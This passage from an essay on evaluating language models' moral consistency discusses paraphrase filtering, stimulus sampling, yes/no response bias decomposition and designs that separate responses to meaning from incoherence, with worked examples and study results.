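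The Maryland pipeline excludes near copies with an 80% limit on shared words, so a ten-word paraphrase of a ten-word question must change at least three of them. *Same Question, Different Answers* suggests ways to do this in its prompts for the paraphrasing model, such as adding "harmless connective words" or using "safe synonyms". That works for arithmetic, where "buys" and "purchases" lead to the same sum, but moral vocabulary has few safe synonyms. "Wrong", "immoral" and "unacceptable" are close in meaning, but someone can find queue-jumping unacceptable without thinking it immoral. So a paraphraser that must change three words and keep the meaning will mostly change the least important words.

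Tight paraphrases still reveal a lot of instability in weak models. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B's answer to the original wording differed from its majority answer across wordings 23% of the time. Its accuracy was the same with either answer because gains and losses cancelled out. Failing a tight test is therefore strong evidence of instability, but passing one is much weaker evidence of a stable value because the test varies the wording so little.

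### Losing the words people argue over

People who disagree about a moral question often disagree about what to call things. Supporters of a law may say "assisted dying" while opponents say "assisted suicide". The judge in the Maryland pipeline has to reject any paraphrase that changes the original's sentiment or assumptions, so it should reject a swap between these two terms. That is defensible, because "suicide" may make a reader think of someone in despair who needs help to go on living.

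A strict filter on wording will leave pairs like "Should assisted dying be legal?" and "Ought assisted dying to be legal?" A model can answer these alike and still give the opposite answer when a user says "assisted suicide". Both terms can name the same practice under the same law, and a settled view about that law should not change with the name. The filter therefore removes the most useful comparison for testing whether the model has such a view.

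Filtering also changes the mix of questions in the test. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs use plain vocabulary and 40 swap one contested term for another. The filter keeps 90% of the plain pairs and 30% of the contested ones:

| Kind of pair | Before filtering | After filtering | Model's flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 54 | 3% |
| Contested | 40 | 12 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 66 | 9.8% before, 6.1% after |

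The overall flip rate falls by more than a third, even though the model's behavior on both kinds of pair hasn't changed. The 9.8% isn't a clean measure of instability either, because some of the flips on contested pairs may be justified. Reporting the two rates separately would at least show readers where the flips occur.

### Discarding the pairs that flipped

A tester can also go wrong by checking for differences in meaning only where the model changed its answer. Suppose a model flips on 12 of 100 pairs. The tester rereads those 12, finds a subtle difference in 8, and discards those 8. She then reports 4 flips in 92 pairs, or 4.3%.

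She never reread the 88 pairs that the model answered alike. If 30 of those contain equally subtle differences, applying the same standard to them would leave 4 flips in 62 pairs, or 6.5%. If she discarded every pair that flipped, she would get 0% for any model. When she treats a changed answer as a sign that the questions differ, she assumes the consistency that the test is supposed to measure. Rereading only the flipped pairs also hides a different failing, since a model that gives the same answer to two different questions may have missed the difference.

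Flips are still a sensible place to look for drift. The tester just has to judge the pairs without knowing which ones flipped.

The Maryland pipeline could have a milder form of the problem, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote and judged the paraphrases and was also one of the models tested. If it judged whether two questions meant the same thing by how it would answer each, it would tend to reject pairs to which it would have given different answers.

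It had the lowest mismatch rate of the 13 models on both mathematical benchmarks. But it was also the most accurate on their original questions, and a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 was the more consistent of the two. So the results don't clearly show favoritism, though they don't rule it out.

### Wordings as a sample

Psychologists worried about narrow sets of test materials long before language models existed. In the mid-20th century, Egon Brunswik accused his colleagues of what the Brunswik Society (2022) calls a "double standard". They sampled people carefully, but generalized from a few laboratory conditions to untested ones without justifying this. He proposed representative design, which means sampling situations from the environment in which people actually act.

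The psychologist Herbert Clark (1973) applied a similar criticism to words in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Suppose people recognize 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. A test that treats only the people as a sample can show that other people would probably recognize those same nouns faster, but not that people recognize nouns in general faster than verbs, because another 20 nouns might give a different result. According to Raaijmakers (1999), this critique profoundly affected how researchers analyzed such data, but misconceptions about it remained common.

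Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that using too few examples can also create a confound. They imagine a researcher who compares "Mirajoul" with "Fred" to test whether names of several syllables make people seem more intelligent. Any difference could come from the ethnicity readers associate with each name. They say that with one name per category, the functional sample size is one, no matter how many people take part.

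Their best evidence comes from studies of whether jurors believe child witnesses. Earlier studies disagreed about whether children were less credible than adults, more credible, or no different. Most had used one child and one adult reading from a script. Wells and two colleagues then filmed 42 witnesses, 14 in each of three age groups, and had 294 people rate them. Ratings varied much more within each age group than between groups, so the earlier studies had mostly compared one particular child with one particular adult.

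Testers can easily make the same mistake with prompts. A tester who wants to know whether emotional language makes a model judge more harshly might write one emotional wording and one plain wording, and run each 500 times. She would learn a lot about those two sentences but little about emotional language in general. Using two examples of each kind is not much better. Wells and Windschitl point out that even if the categories don't differ, there is a one-in-three chance that both examples of one will score above both examples of the other.

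Researchers often overlook that a study has used only one example of each category. Wells and Windschitl sent psychologists a description of a study in which passers-by gave directions more often to "the male accomplice" than to "the female accomplice". Of the faculty members who replied, fewer than 15% objected that the study used only one man and one woman. When the description named the two as Frank and Judy, 63% did. A tester could help readers notice the same problem by printing the actual sentences in her results instead of labels such as "emotional framing".

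Adding participants doesn't solve the problem. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* explains that if the set of stimuli stays the same, the chance of detecting a real effect typically does not approach 100% as the number of participants grows. Its example is the "risky shift", a supposed tendency of groups to make riskier decisions than individuals. Almost all of that literature used one set of problems, which later proved highly unrepresentative. The article recommends that replications use new stimuli as well as new people. Researchers ignored such advice partly because traditional analysis of variance made it awkward to treat both people and stimuli as samples.

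Tal Yarkoni broadened the complaint in 2022, arguing that psychologists routinely state conclusions about people in general when their statistics cover only the particular stimuli, tasks and settings they used.

Wells and Windschitl don't think every study needs a large sample of stimuli. They concede that it is often impossible to define the population of stimuli, and that no formula gives the right number to use. They would accept a single stimulus if it isn't plausible that the examples in a category differ in any way that matters. A tester could reasonably claim that typos don't differ in this way, but the claim is much less plausible for ways of describing an abortion.

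### How many wordings, and how many runs

The cost of using too few wordings can be calculated. Suppose a tester wants to estimate how often a model answers "permissible" to a question, averaged over all the equivalent ways of asking it. She uses K wordings and runs each one R times. The variance of her average is:

Var = σ_w² / K + σ_r² / (K × R)

Here σ_w is the standard deviation, across wordings, of the model's true rate of answering "permissible", and σ_r² is the variance between runs of the same wording. For a yes/no answer with a true rate of *p*, σ_r² is *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.25 when *p* is near 50%.

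If a test makes 1,000 calls to the model and σ_w is 0.10, two wordings run 500 times each give a variance of 0.01/2 + 0.25/1,000 = 0.00525 and a standard error of √0.00525 ≈ 0.072. Twenty wordings run 50 times each give a variance of 0.01/20 + 0.25/1,000 = 0.00075 and a standard error of 0.027.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.047 |
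| 20 | 50 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.019 |

Every row uses the same number of calls. With two wordings, the estimate could easily be off by 14 percentage points, compared with about 5 points with twenty. Making more calls hardly helps if the tester keeps the same two wordings. After a million calls, the standard error would still be 0.071, because repeated runs reduce only the second term.

Tight filtering can make a small sample look better than it is. If the filter keeps only wordings that resemble one another, σ_w might fall from 0.10 to 0.03. Two wordings would then give a standard error of 0.026, about the same as twenty wordings from the wider range. But that standard error applies only to the filtered wordings. If the tester presents the result as an estimate of how the model answers the question however people ask it, her margin of error is much too small.

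The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the wordings are a random sample from the population the tester cares about. The second assumption rarely holds. When one model writes all the paraphrases from one prompt, they may share features such as a formal tone. If 30% of the wording variance comes from something all twenty wordings share, adding more of them doesn't reduce that part. The variance becomes 0.01 × (0.3 + 0.7/20) + 0.25/1,000 = 0.0036, and the standard error is 0.060, more than double the 0.027 in the table.

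The calculation also assumes that the wordings are equivalent. If they aren't, σ_w includes changes in the answers that the differences in meaning justify, and averaging over twenty different questions gives a precise estimate that doesn't answer any one of them. The formula therefore supports using many wordings from different sources, but only if they pass the equivalence check.

### Whether strict paraphrases give a lower bound

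*Same Question, Different Answers* defends narrow paraphrase sets on the grounds that real users vary their wording more than a validated pipeline does. It argues that a model that is unstable even on carefully matched wordings is likely to be at least as unstable in real use. The measured rates of instability would then be lower bounds.

One of the paper's measures is the share of questions on which the model's answers disagree at least once. Adding wordings can create disagreements but cannot remove any. So if users' wordings include all the ones in the test, the share will be at least as high for users' wordings as for the test's.

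The average rate of conflicting answers also depends on near copies, which the pipeline removes along with loose paraphrases. Real users presumably send many nearly identical messages, and models should usually answer those alike. If such messages are common, two users could be less likely to get conflicting answers than two paraphrases in the test are.

The mismatch rate has another weakness as a lower bound, because it depends on the answer to the benchmark's original wording, which models may have seen in training. On GSM8K, the average accuracy of all 13 models was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals. Familiarity with the original text could explain the drop, but so could awkward or faulty paraphrases. The paper points out that models also often fail on the original and succeed on a paraphrase, which memorization can't explain. But if familiarity does contribute,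 the mismatch rate includes an effect that users who never type the benchmark's wording won't encounter.

Faulty paraphrases also weaken the claim. They probably inflated GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate on GSM8K, which makes that figure less reliable as a lower bound. The models ran with sampling turned off, which has the opposite effect because it excludes the random variation that users often see.

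The claim is therefore a reasonable guess about factual and mathematical questions, though it is well supported for only one of the measures. It is harder to apply to values. Someone who asks about "assisted suicide" may be asking a slightly different question from someone who asks about "assisted dying", so a model's answers may well vary more in real use than in a strict test. But some of that extra variation will be justified, so even if a strict test gives a lower bound on how often answers change, it doesn't give one on how often they are incoherent.

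### Familiar dilemmas and the work of noticing

Testers control the story as well as the question. A short vignette is easier to paraphrase faithfully than a long account of someone's life because it has fewer details. Many of the short vignettes in use are also old. In the trolley problem, for example, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A model that gives the same verdict on five wordings of this problem may be applying a value, or it may have recognized a famous dilemma and repeated the usual answer. Changing "trolley" to "tram" won't show which of these the model is doing.

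Short vignettes also don't test whether a model notices a moral problem in the first place. An AI assistant might be asked to summarize 40 emails about an office move, one of which mentions that switching off the power on Saturday will affect a tenant upstairs who depends on a ventilator. If a tester asks the model whether it is wrong to cut off power to a ventilator for an office move, it will probably say "yes" however she words the question. The same model might still leave the tenant out of its summary of the emails.

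*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) criticizes the whole field on these grounds. It reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Sixty-six used fixed sets of test cases, which newer models may have seen in training. More than half used artificial dilemmas, and only 14 used cases from real life. By the review's count, just one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered morally in it, an ability the review calls moral sensitivity. It says that the usual vignettes do "99% of the work" for the model.

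The 99% figure is rhetorical, since nobody has measured it, but the argument behind it is sound. People who need moral advice often don't know which facts are relevant, and an AI agent at work has nobody to pick them out for it. Snoswell and colleagues suggest testing models on the full records that real agents produce, not just the moment of decision. They would keep consistency tests, since treating morally similar situations alike is one of their four marks of a reasonable agent, but they want models to show it in less tidy situations.

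Some experimental evidence supports their view. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had six models and some members of the public respond to 12 published vignettes. Each respondent had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a verdict and say what else they would want to know. About 590 other people then compared the responses in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks, and several did better.

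The researchers repeated the experiment with 12 new scenarios from an unpublished collection, in which the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the human respondents at identifying what mattered morally. The paper reports the results as log-odds, which convert into the chance that a judge would prefer the model's list of features to the human one:

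| Model | Published vignettes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. The direction is clear for Claude and DeepSeek, but the differences are modest, and all six models are now old. The human responses were also better than average, because the researchers picked the best of several for each vignette.

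The cause of the drop is unclear. The new scenarios were unfamiliar as well as noisier, and the researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language so that the wording wouldn't cue particular responses. A model might have done worse because it couldn't recall a published discussion, because it couldn't find the relevant facts, or because the words that usually signal a moral problem were gone. In the last case, the tight control of wording would itself have caused the drop. Even the new scenarios came with a request to list the morally relevant features, which implies that there are some, and the assistant with the 40 emails gets no such hint.

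Realistic cases tend to be longer, which makes equivalence harder to maintain and gives testers a fair reason to prefer short ones. Suppose a paraphrasing model changes something important in 2% of the sentences it rewrites. A three-sentence vignette then has about a 6% chance of containing such a change, and a 40-sentence account about 55%. A tester who wants realistic material can avoid most of this risk by rewording only the question about the story.

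## Designs that separate a response to meaning from incoherence

An ordinary consistency test can show that a model's answer changed, but not why. Finding the reason requires a test in which a model responding to meaning would give different results from one responding only to wording. The simplest design keeps the story the same and varies only how the model has to answer, since few differences in meaning could then justify a changed verdict.

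### One story, many ways to answer

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran a very large experiment of this kind. Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models answered 20 dilemmas about matters such as assisted suicide, ransom payments and killing a tyrant. They ran in 23 configurations, which differ in how much reasoning the model may do before answering. The dilemmas come from the study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which models leaned towards "no" and people didn't. In each one, the cost-benefit course does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and the alternative keeps to the rule. The experiment took 1.35 million trials, each in a fresh conversation, and the text of a story never changed. (The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about a vet.)

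Suppose the prompt asks "Do you approve?" of the cost-benefit course and ends with "Answer only with yes or no". A model that replies "yes" affirms something, but it also produces a particular word and picks the option mentioned first. Huang separated these three things by testing them in every combination. Some versions changed "approve" to "oppose", some changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", and some replaced the two words with neutral labels ("A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse).

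Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the cost-benefit course when this takes a "yes" (the "approve" version), and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no" (the "oppose" version). Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against the course) to 1 (always for it), and b measures the pull of the response form. A positive b is a pull towards "yes" and a negative b a pull towards "no". Some invented respondents show how this works:

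| Respondent | p₊ ("yes" to "approve") | p₋ ("no" to "oppose") | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly in favor | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Firmly against | 0% | 0% | −1 | 0 |
| Says "no" to everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | −1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Leans in favor, but is drawn to "no" | 40% | 90% | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Testing both orders of "yes" and "no" splits b further into the pull of the word and the pull of the position, because changing the order reverses only the pull of the position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a b of −0.91 when "yes" came first, and its results imply about −0.48 when "no" came first. Half the sum of the two values is the pull of the word (−0.70), and half their difference is the pull of the position (−0.21, towards whichever option came last).

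Even with neutral labels, a model can still favor whichever label means "yes". Huang calls this verdict attachment and measures it on the same scale.

| Configuration | b with "yes" first | Pull of the word | Pull of the position | Preference for affirming (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
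| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 tended to choose the word "no" and the last option, but showed no clear tendency to reject things when "A" and "B" replaced the words. Only the answer labels changed, so the models were clearly responding to the word "no" itself rather than to the question's meaning.

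Luna is harder to interpret. It would pass a conventional test, yet with neutral labels it tended to affirm both that it approved and that it opposed. Huang concludes that a near-zero result on yes/no questions can hide a strong preference for affirming. But if Luna also had that preference on plain yes/no questions, an equally strong pull away from the word "yes" would have to cancel it. When the labels were "I do" and "I do not", the pull was towards "I do". So Luna's preference for affirming may arise only when it has to translate its answer into a label.

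All 23 configurations had at least one pull whose 95% interval excluded zero. After correcting for the number of comparisons and ignoring pulls of 0.05 or less, 20 still did. Reasoning often helped; for example, Sonnet 4.5's b shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost its pull towards a position but kept its pull towards "no".

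### Ratings and free text

Huang also measured the models' stances without yes/no answers, by having the models rate how acceptable each course was. The scales (0 to 10, for example) and phrasings varied. The stance, called θ (theta), is the rating of the cost-benefit course minus the rating of the alternative, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A model's θ for one dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent ways of asking, and only about a tenth of that variation was noise between repeats.

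These figures look small next to a pull of 0.91. The comparison makes the ratings look somewhat better than they are, because subtracting one rating from the other cancels any tendency to rate everything high. But subtraction is easy, and removing that bias is a good reason to ask about both courses.

In a third format, the models stated in their own words what they would do, and two judge models from different companies classified each reply by the course of action chosen. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never assigned one of these replies to opposite courses. Huang read 120 replies selected for their difficulty. Huang and the judges almost always agreed on which course a model had chosen, but disagreed more often about whether it had chosen one at all.

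The free-text stances correlated with the ratings at a median of 0.87, and equally well with z. A model therefore ranks the dilemmas in much the same order in all three formats, which suggests that they measure something in common. A correlation doesn't show that the formats agree on where approval begins, so a model could still approve of a borderline act in free text and reject it in a yes/no answer.

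### Are "approve" and "oppose" opposites?

The calculation of b assumes that anyone who doesn't approve is opposed. A neutral respondent can say "no" to both, which gives a b of −1 even if they have no attraction to the word. Huang acknowledges this and gives several reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the results.

The models nearly always chose a course in free text, but this is weak evidence that they have a preference. At least one of the twelve free-text prompts began "You must decide", and someone with no preference can still pick a course when told to. Stronger evidence is that the pull towards "no" collapsed when arbitrary labels replaced the answer words. A neutral model would reject both approval and opposition under any labels, which would have made the last column of the results table strongly negative for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

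The supplement to the paper tests the assumption directly, with what it calls a mirror experiment. It replaces most of the approve/oppose pairs with questions about complementary actions, in the style of the earlier hospital example ("Do you stop the trial?" and "Do you let the trial continue?"). Since one of the two must happen, neutrality no longer excuses a "no" to both. Three configurations, all without reasoning, went through the whole set again:

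| Measure | Approve/oppose | Complementary actions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, b with "yes" first | −0.74 | −0.94 |
| Sonnet 4.5, b with "yes" first | −0.91 | −0.96 |
| Luna, b with "yes" first | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Luna, preference for affirming (A/B labels) | +0.42 | +0.13 |

With the new questions, the tendency to answer "no" grew in both Claude models, which now answered "no" to almost everything. If neutrality had caused this tendency, the new questions should have reduced it. The models' answers are therefore harder to defend than they were before the mirror experiment.

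Luna's preference for affirming shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on the labels, and no longer differed reliably from zero. Part of this drop may be due to what the questions mean. Someone who is torn can approve of an act in one respect and oppose it in another, but she can't both stop a trial and let it continue. If so, some of Luna's 0.42 was a defensible response to two compatible questions. However, the same change of questions also gave Luna a clear bias towards answering "no", which ambivalence doesn't justify.

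Huang accepts that the size of each pull depends on how the opposite question is phrased, and limits the figure of 0.42 to the approve/oppose version. Changes in the models over time are unlikely to explain the differences, because the models' average stance moved by less than 0.01 on the prompts that were identical in both rounds. Repeating prompts is a worthwhile check, since one order effect in Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved in seven weeks while the model kept the same identifier. A tester should therefore run all the wordings in the same period.

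### Why a decided model looks immune

A small b can mean that the response form hardly affects the model, or that the model has already made up its mind about these particular dilemmas. Huang separates the two with a curve:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the stance θ comes from the ratings. The susceptibility m is how far the response form shifts the model's effective stance. The parameter s is how gradually the model's answers change from one course to the other as θ rises. When s is small, the answers change abruptly near θ = 0, where the model is undecided.

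Take a model with m = 0.3 and s = 0.2. If θ = 0.1, then p₊ = σ(0.4/0.2) = σ(2) ≈ 0.881 and p₋ = σ(−0.2/0.2) = σ(−1) ≈ 0.269, so b is about 0.61. The same model looks very different on a dilemma it has decided:

| θ | p₊ | p₋ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.612 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.251 |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.045 |

The model's susceptibility is 0.3 in every row, but a tester who used only clear-cut questions would hardly see it.

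The curve helps to interpret some of the near-zero results. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no pull towards either word (estimated m of −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.09), so it is probably not very susceptible. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, so its small average is much weaker evidence of low susceptibility.

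Huang also tested whether the curve, fitted to Haiku 4.5's answers, could predict results for ten new dilemmas. Huang collected ratings for them and recorded the predictions before processing any of the yes/no answers. The predicted pull of the word was −0.44, and the observed pull was −0.49. For position, the predicted pull was −0.37 and the observed pull was −0.32. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor (correlations of 0.20 and 0.39), and for position, reusing the old average of −0.33 would have come closer. The curve therefore describes reasonably well why pulls vary, but it can't yet predict which dilemma will flip.

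A slight difference in meaning, such as "deceive" making an act seem slightly worse than "lie" does, should change a model's answer mostly on questions where it was already near the border between answers. A tester can use ratings to find those questions before comparing any wordings.

### Stating the suspected implication

Huang's experiment kept the stories the same, so it can't show whether a model has a reason for distinguishing two descriptions of an act. A tester who suspects that one wording implies something extra can state the implication in both wordings and check whether the model's answers still differ.

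Take the earlier pair about hiring "private contractors" or "mercenaries" to guard an embassy. The tester suspects that "mercenaries" implies guards who would switch sides for more money. She asks both questions as they stand, then adds a sentence saying that these guards would switch sides, then one saying that they would not. The invented figures are shares of "yes" over many runs:

| Added to both wordings | Contractors | Mercenaries | Gap |
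|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 43% | 27 points |
| The guards would switch sides for more pay | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| The guards would not switch sides for more pay | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

This pattern is evidence that the model is responding to meaning, because the fact makes a large difference and the noun makes hardly any once the prompt settles that fact. If the gap had stayed near 27 points in every row, the suspected implication would not explain it. That result would suggest that the model was responding to the word itself, although "mercenaries" might imply something else that the tester hasn't thought of.

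The gap can also close for the wrong reason. If an added sentence moved the model in the worked example from θ = 0.1 to θ = 0.9, its b would fall from 0.61 to 0.045 without any change in its susceptibility. The tester should therefore distrust a closed gap if both answers are near 0% or 100%. Extra text might also close the gap just by distracting from the noun. The tester can check for this by adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length to both wordings, which shouldn't close a gap that comes from meaning.

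This method works well for presuppositions. If a tester begins both spying questions with "The government spies on its citizens", neither question assumes anything the other doesn't. The method works less well for connotation, because adding "no contempt intended" to a question about mercenaries would only draw attention to the contempt.

Mandel and DeKay used versions of this design to test people on the disease problem. For models, it is mostly a proposal, at least for testing answers to value questions. Parikh's study of everyday decisions is close to this design, because naming both options in the prompt nearly removed the effect of "right?".

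### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

A model that gave the same answer to every prompt would get a perfect score on a consistency test. Testers can catch this by pairing changes that should not affect the answer (negative controls) with changes that should (positive controls). *Beyond Accuracy* similarly required a system to distinguish "teacher" from "accredited teacher".

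In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Haas and colleagues (2026) give a broader reason for using both. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), they distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). A model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it, which they call the facsimile problem. They also point out that many considerations interact in a moral judgment and that some of those present are irrelevant, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as moral multidimensionality. A model that judges for appropriate reasons should change its verdict when one of those reasons changes and keep it when only an irrelevant detail does.

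Suppose three models face equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant changes:

| Model | Relevant changes that flip the answer | Irrelevant changes that flip the answer | Overall flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |
| C | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The separate rates show that only A responds differently to the two kinds of change, although C looks best on the overall flip rate. B's answers shift with almost any change, which suggests incoherence. C may not be responding to the content of the questions, or it may have firm views on all of them. To find out which, the tester would need questions closer to the point where C's answer would switch.

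Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, ran the positive half of this design on 22 models. They started from ambiguous dilemmas in the MoralChoice collection of Scherrer and colleagues and had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each, which they reviewed by hand. All three kinds of change are known to shift human judgment:

- A consequentialist variation spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, with a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life".
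- An emotional variation describes suffering vividly, for example by mentioning "terrified screams".
- A relational variation puts someone close to the decision-maker at risk, for example by turning hostages into "your family".

The final set has 302 dilemmas and 585 variations. Each model answered each version 60 times, across three question forms and both option orders, so that a preference for one layout would average out. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The consequentialist variations had the largest average effect and the relational ones the smallest.

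The order was reversed among 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas. Their willingness to break the rule rose by 12.2 points with the relational variations, 10.5 with the emotional ones and 8.3 with the consequentialist ones. Even when a model's verdicts resembled people's on the original dilemmas, the variations didn't necessarily shift its verdicts on the same dilemmas as theirs.

These results make it hard to argue that the models ignore content. But people's judgments sometimes shift in response to changes that shouldn't affect them. The relational shift is easy to defend, because many moral views allow someone to do more for her own family than for strangers. A mention of screams, however, may add nothing to a story that already describes the danger, and the shift could then be as much a bias in people as in models. In the consequentialist variations, Sauter and Schirmer tried to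 keep the underlying outcomes fixed, so a model that had already inferred the benefit had little reason to change its judgment when the prompt spelled it out.

All three variations also favor breaking the rule, so a model that became more likely to break rules whenever a story got longer or more vivid would produce the same average shifts. Adding one variation with an irrelevant detail of equal length and another with a detail that favors keeping the rule would test for this.

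Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted less than older ones. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that the newer models hold more firmly to rules. Alternatively, the newer models may be further from the border, as in the θ = 0.9 row above. But across all 22 models, the size of the shift didn't clearly depend on how strongly a model had favored the rule at the start, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

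Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits are negative controls, and one study could easily combine such edits with relevant changes to the same stories. The tester still has to judge which changes are relevant, and this is the judgment that makes paraphrase sets doubtful. But here she can use only clear cases, such as a victim's consent for a relevant change and the weather for an irrelevant one. She should also add about the same amount of text in both kinds of edit, because relevant changes tend to be longer.

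### Predicting the direction of a shift

A tester who looks for a difference in meaning only after seeing a flip can nearly always find one. If she writes down beforehand which wording she expects to get more "yes" answers, and why, the results can show that she was wrong. For the two questions about a path to citizenship, she would predict more "yes" answers to the "should" wording than to the "the government's responsibility" wording.

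Suppose a tester predicts how differences in meaning within many pairs of paraphrases will shift a model's answers, and the answers shift by more than the noise floor on 40 pairs. If 34 of those shifts go in the direction she predicted, chance is a poor explanation, because coin tosses would match at least 34 of her 40 predictions only about four times in a million. If only 22 do, the shifts are real but unrelated to the meanings she had in mind. That result favors incoherence, though it could also mean that she misread her own questions.

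Success can mislead, because the associations of a word usually point the same way as its meaning. With "lie" and "deceive", for example, a drop in "permissible" fits both explanations. More useful pairs set the two against each other. Suppose a patient asks a model whether to accept a treatment, and the prompt includes one of these sentences:

- "The mortality rate is 18%, and the average for this disease is 20%."
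- "The survival rate is 78%, and the average for this disease is 80%."

The sentence with the gloomier word describes the better treatment, with 82% survival instead of 78%. A model should recommend accepting that treatment more often if it follows the facts, and less often if it follows the word. The numbers have to be close because a large difference could hide a real effect of the word. A model may also get this right because the prompt states the averages, and still react to the word when a prompt leaves them out.

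Sauter and Schirmer made directional predictions about models for their variations, and Huang's sealed forecasts for Haiku 4.5 covered size as well as direction. A proposed extension is to make such predictions for each pair of paraphrases in a consistency test, with the wording and the meaning pulling the answer in opposite directions.

### Asking what the model took the wording to imply

The tester can also ask the model how it interprets each wording. In a fresh conversation, she shows it one wording and, without requesting a verdict, asks how likely the guards are to switch sides for more pay. She then does the same with the other wording.

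Together with the earlier table, the replies say how large the gap should be. Suppose the model puts the chance at 20% for contractors and 50% for mercenaries. The expected shares of "yes" are:

Contractors: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%

Mercenaries: 0.5 × 28% + 0.5 × 77% ≈ 53%

The model's interpretation therefore accounts for about 17 of the 27 points, and the other 10 may be due to the word alone. If the model had put the chance at 70% for mercenaries, the expected share would have been about 43%, and the interpretation would have explained the whole gap. If it had given 20% for both nouns, nearly the whole gap would have remained unexplained, which would favor incoherence. The arithmetic assumes the model settles on one view of the guards in each run. If it stays uncertain and says "yes" only when the chance is above some threshold, a small difference in interpretation can produce a much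 larger gap.

The greater difficulty is that a model's report of its interpretation may not describe what produced the verdict. The question about switching sides may introduce an idea that played no part in the original answer. If the tester asks after the verdict, in the same conversation, the model may produce an interpretation to fit the verdict it already gave. An open question, such as what the model would assume about the guards, is less leading but harder to score.

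Kilov and colleagues came close to this with tasks that involve listing what matters morally in a case and what information is missing, but they did not compare two wordings of the same case. A natural extension, still only a proposal, is to give a model these tasks under both wordings and check whether the lists differ when the verdicts do.

A mismatch between interpretation and verdict can also arise when a model switches moral perspectives. Haas and colleagues point out that models can answer from several perspectives that may be incompatible, a problem that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists as pluralism. A model might understand both wordings alike but weigh outcomes under one and duties under the other. Its answers to related questions could then be consistent within each wording but contradictory between the two. A tester could look for this by asking the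 model for its reasons as well as the facts. If the reasons change from outcomes to duties and nothing in the wording calls for that, the model has understood the question but has no settled view on it.
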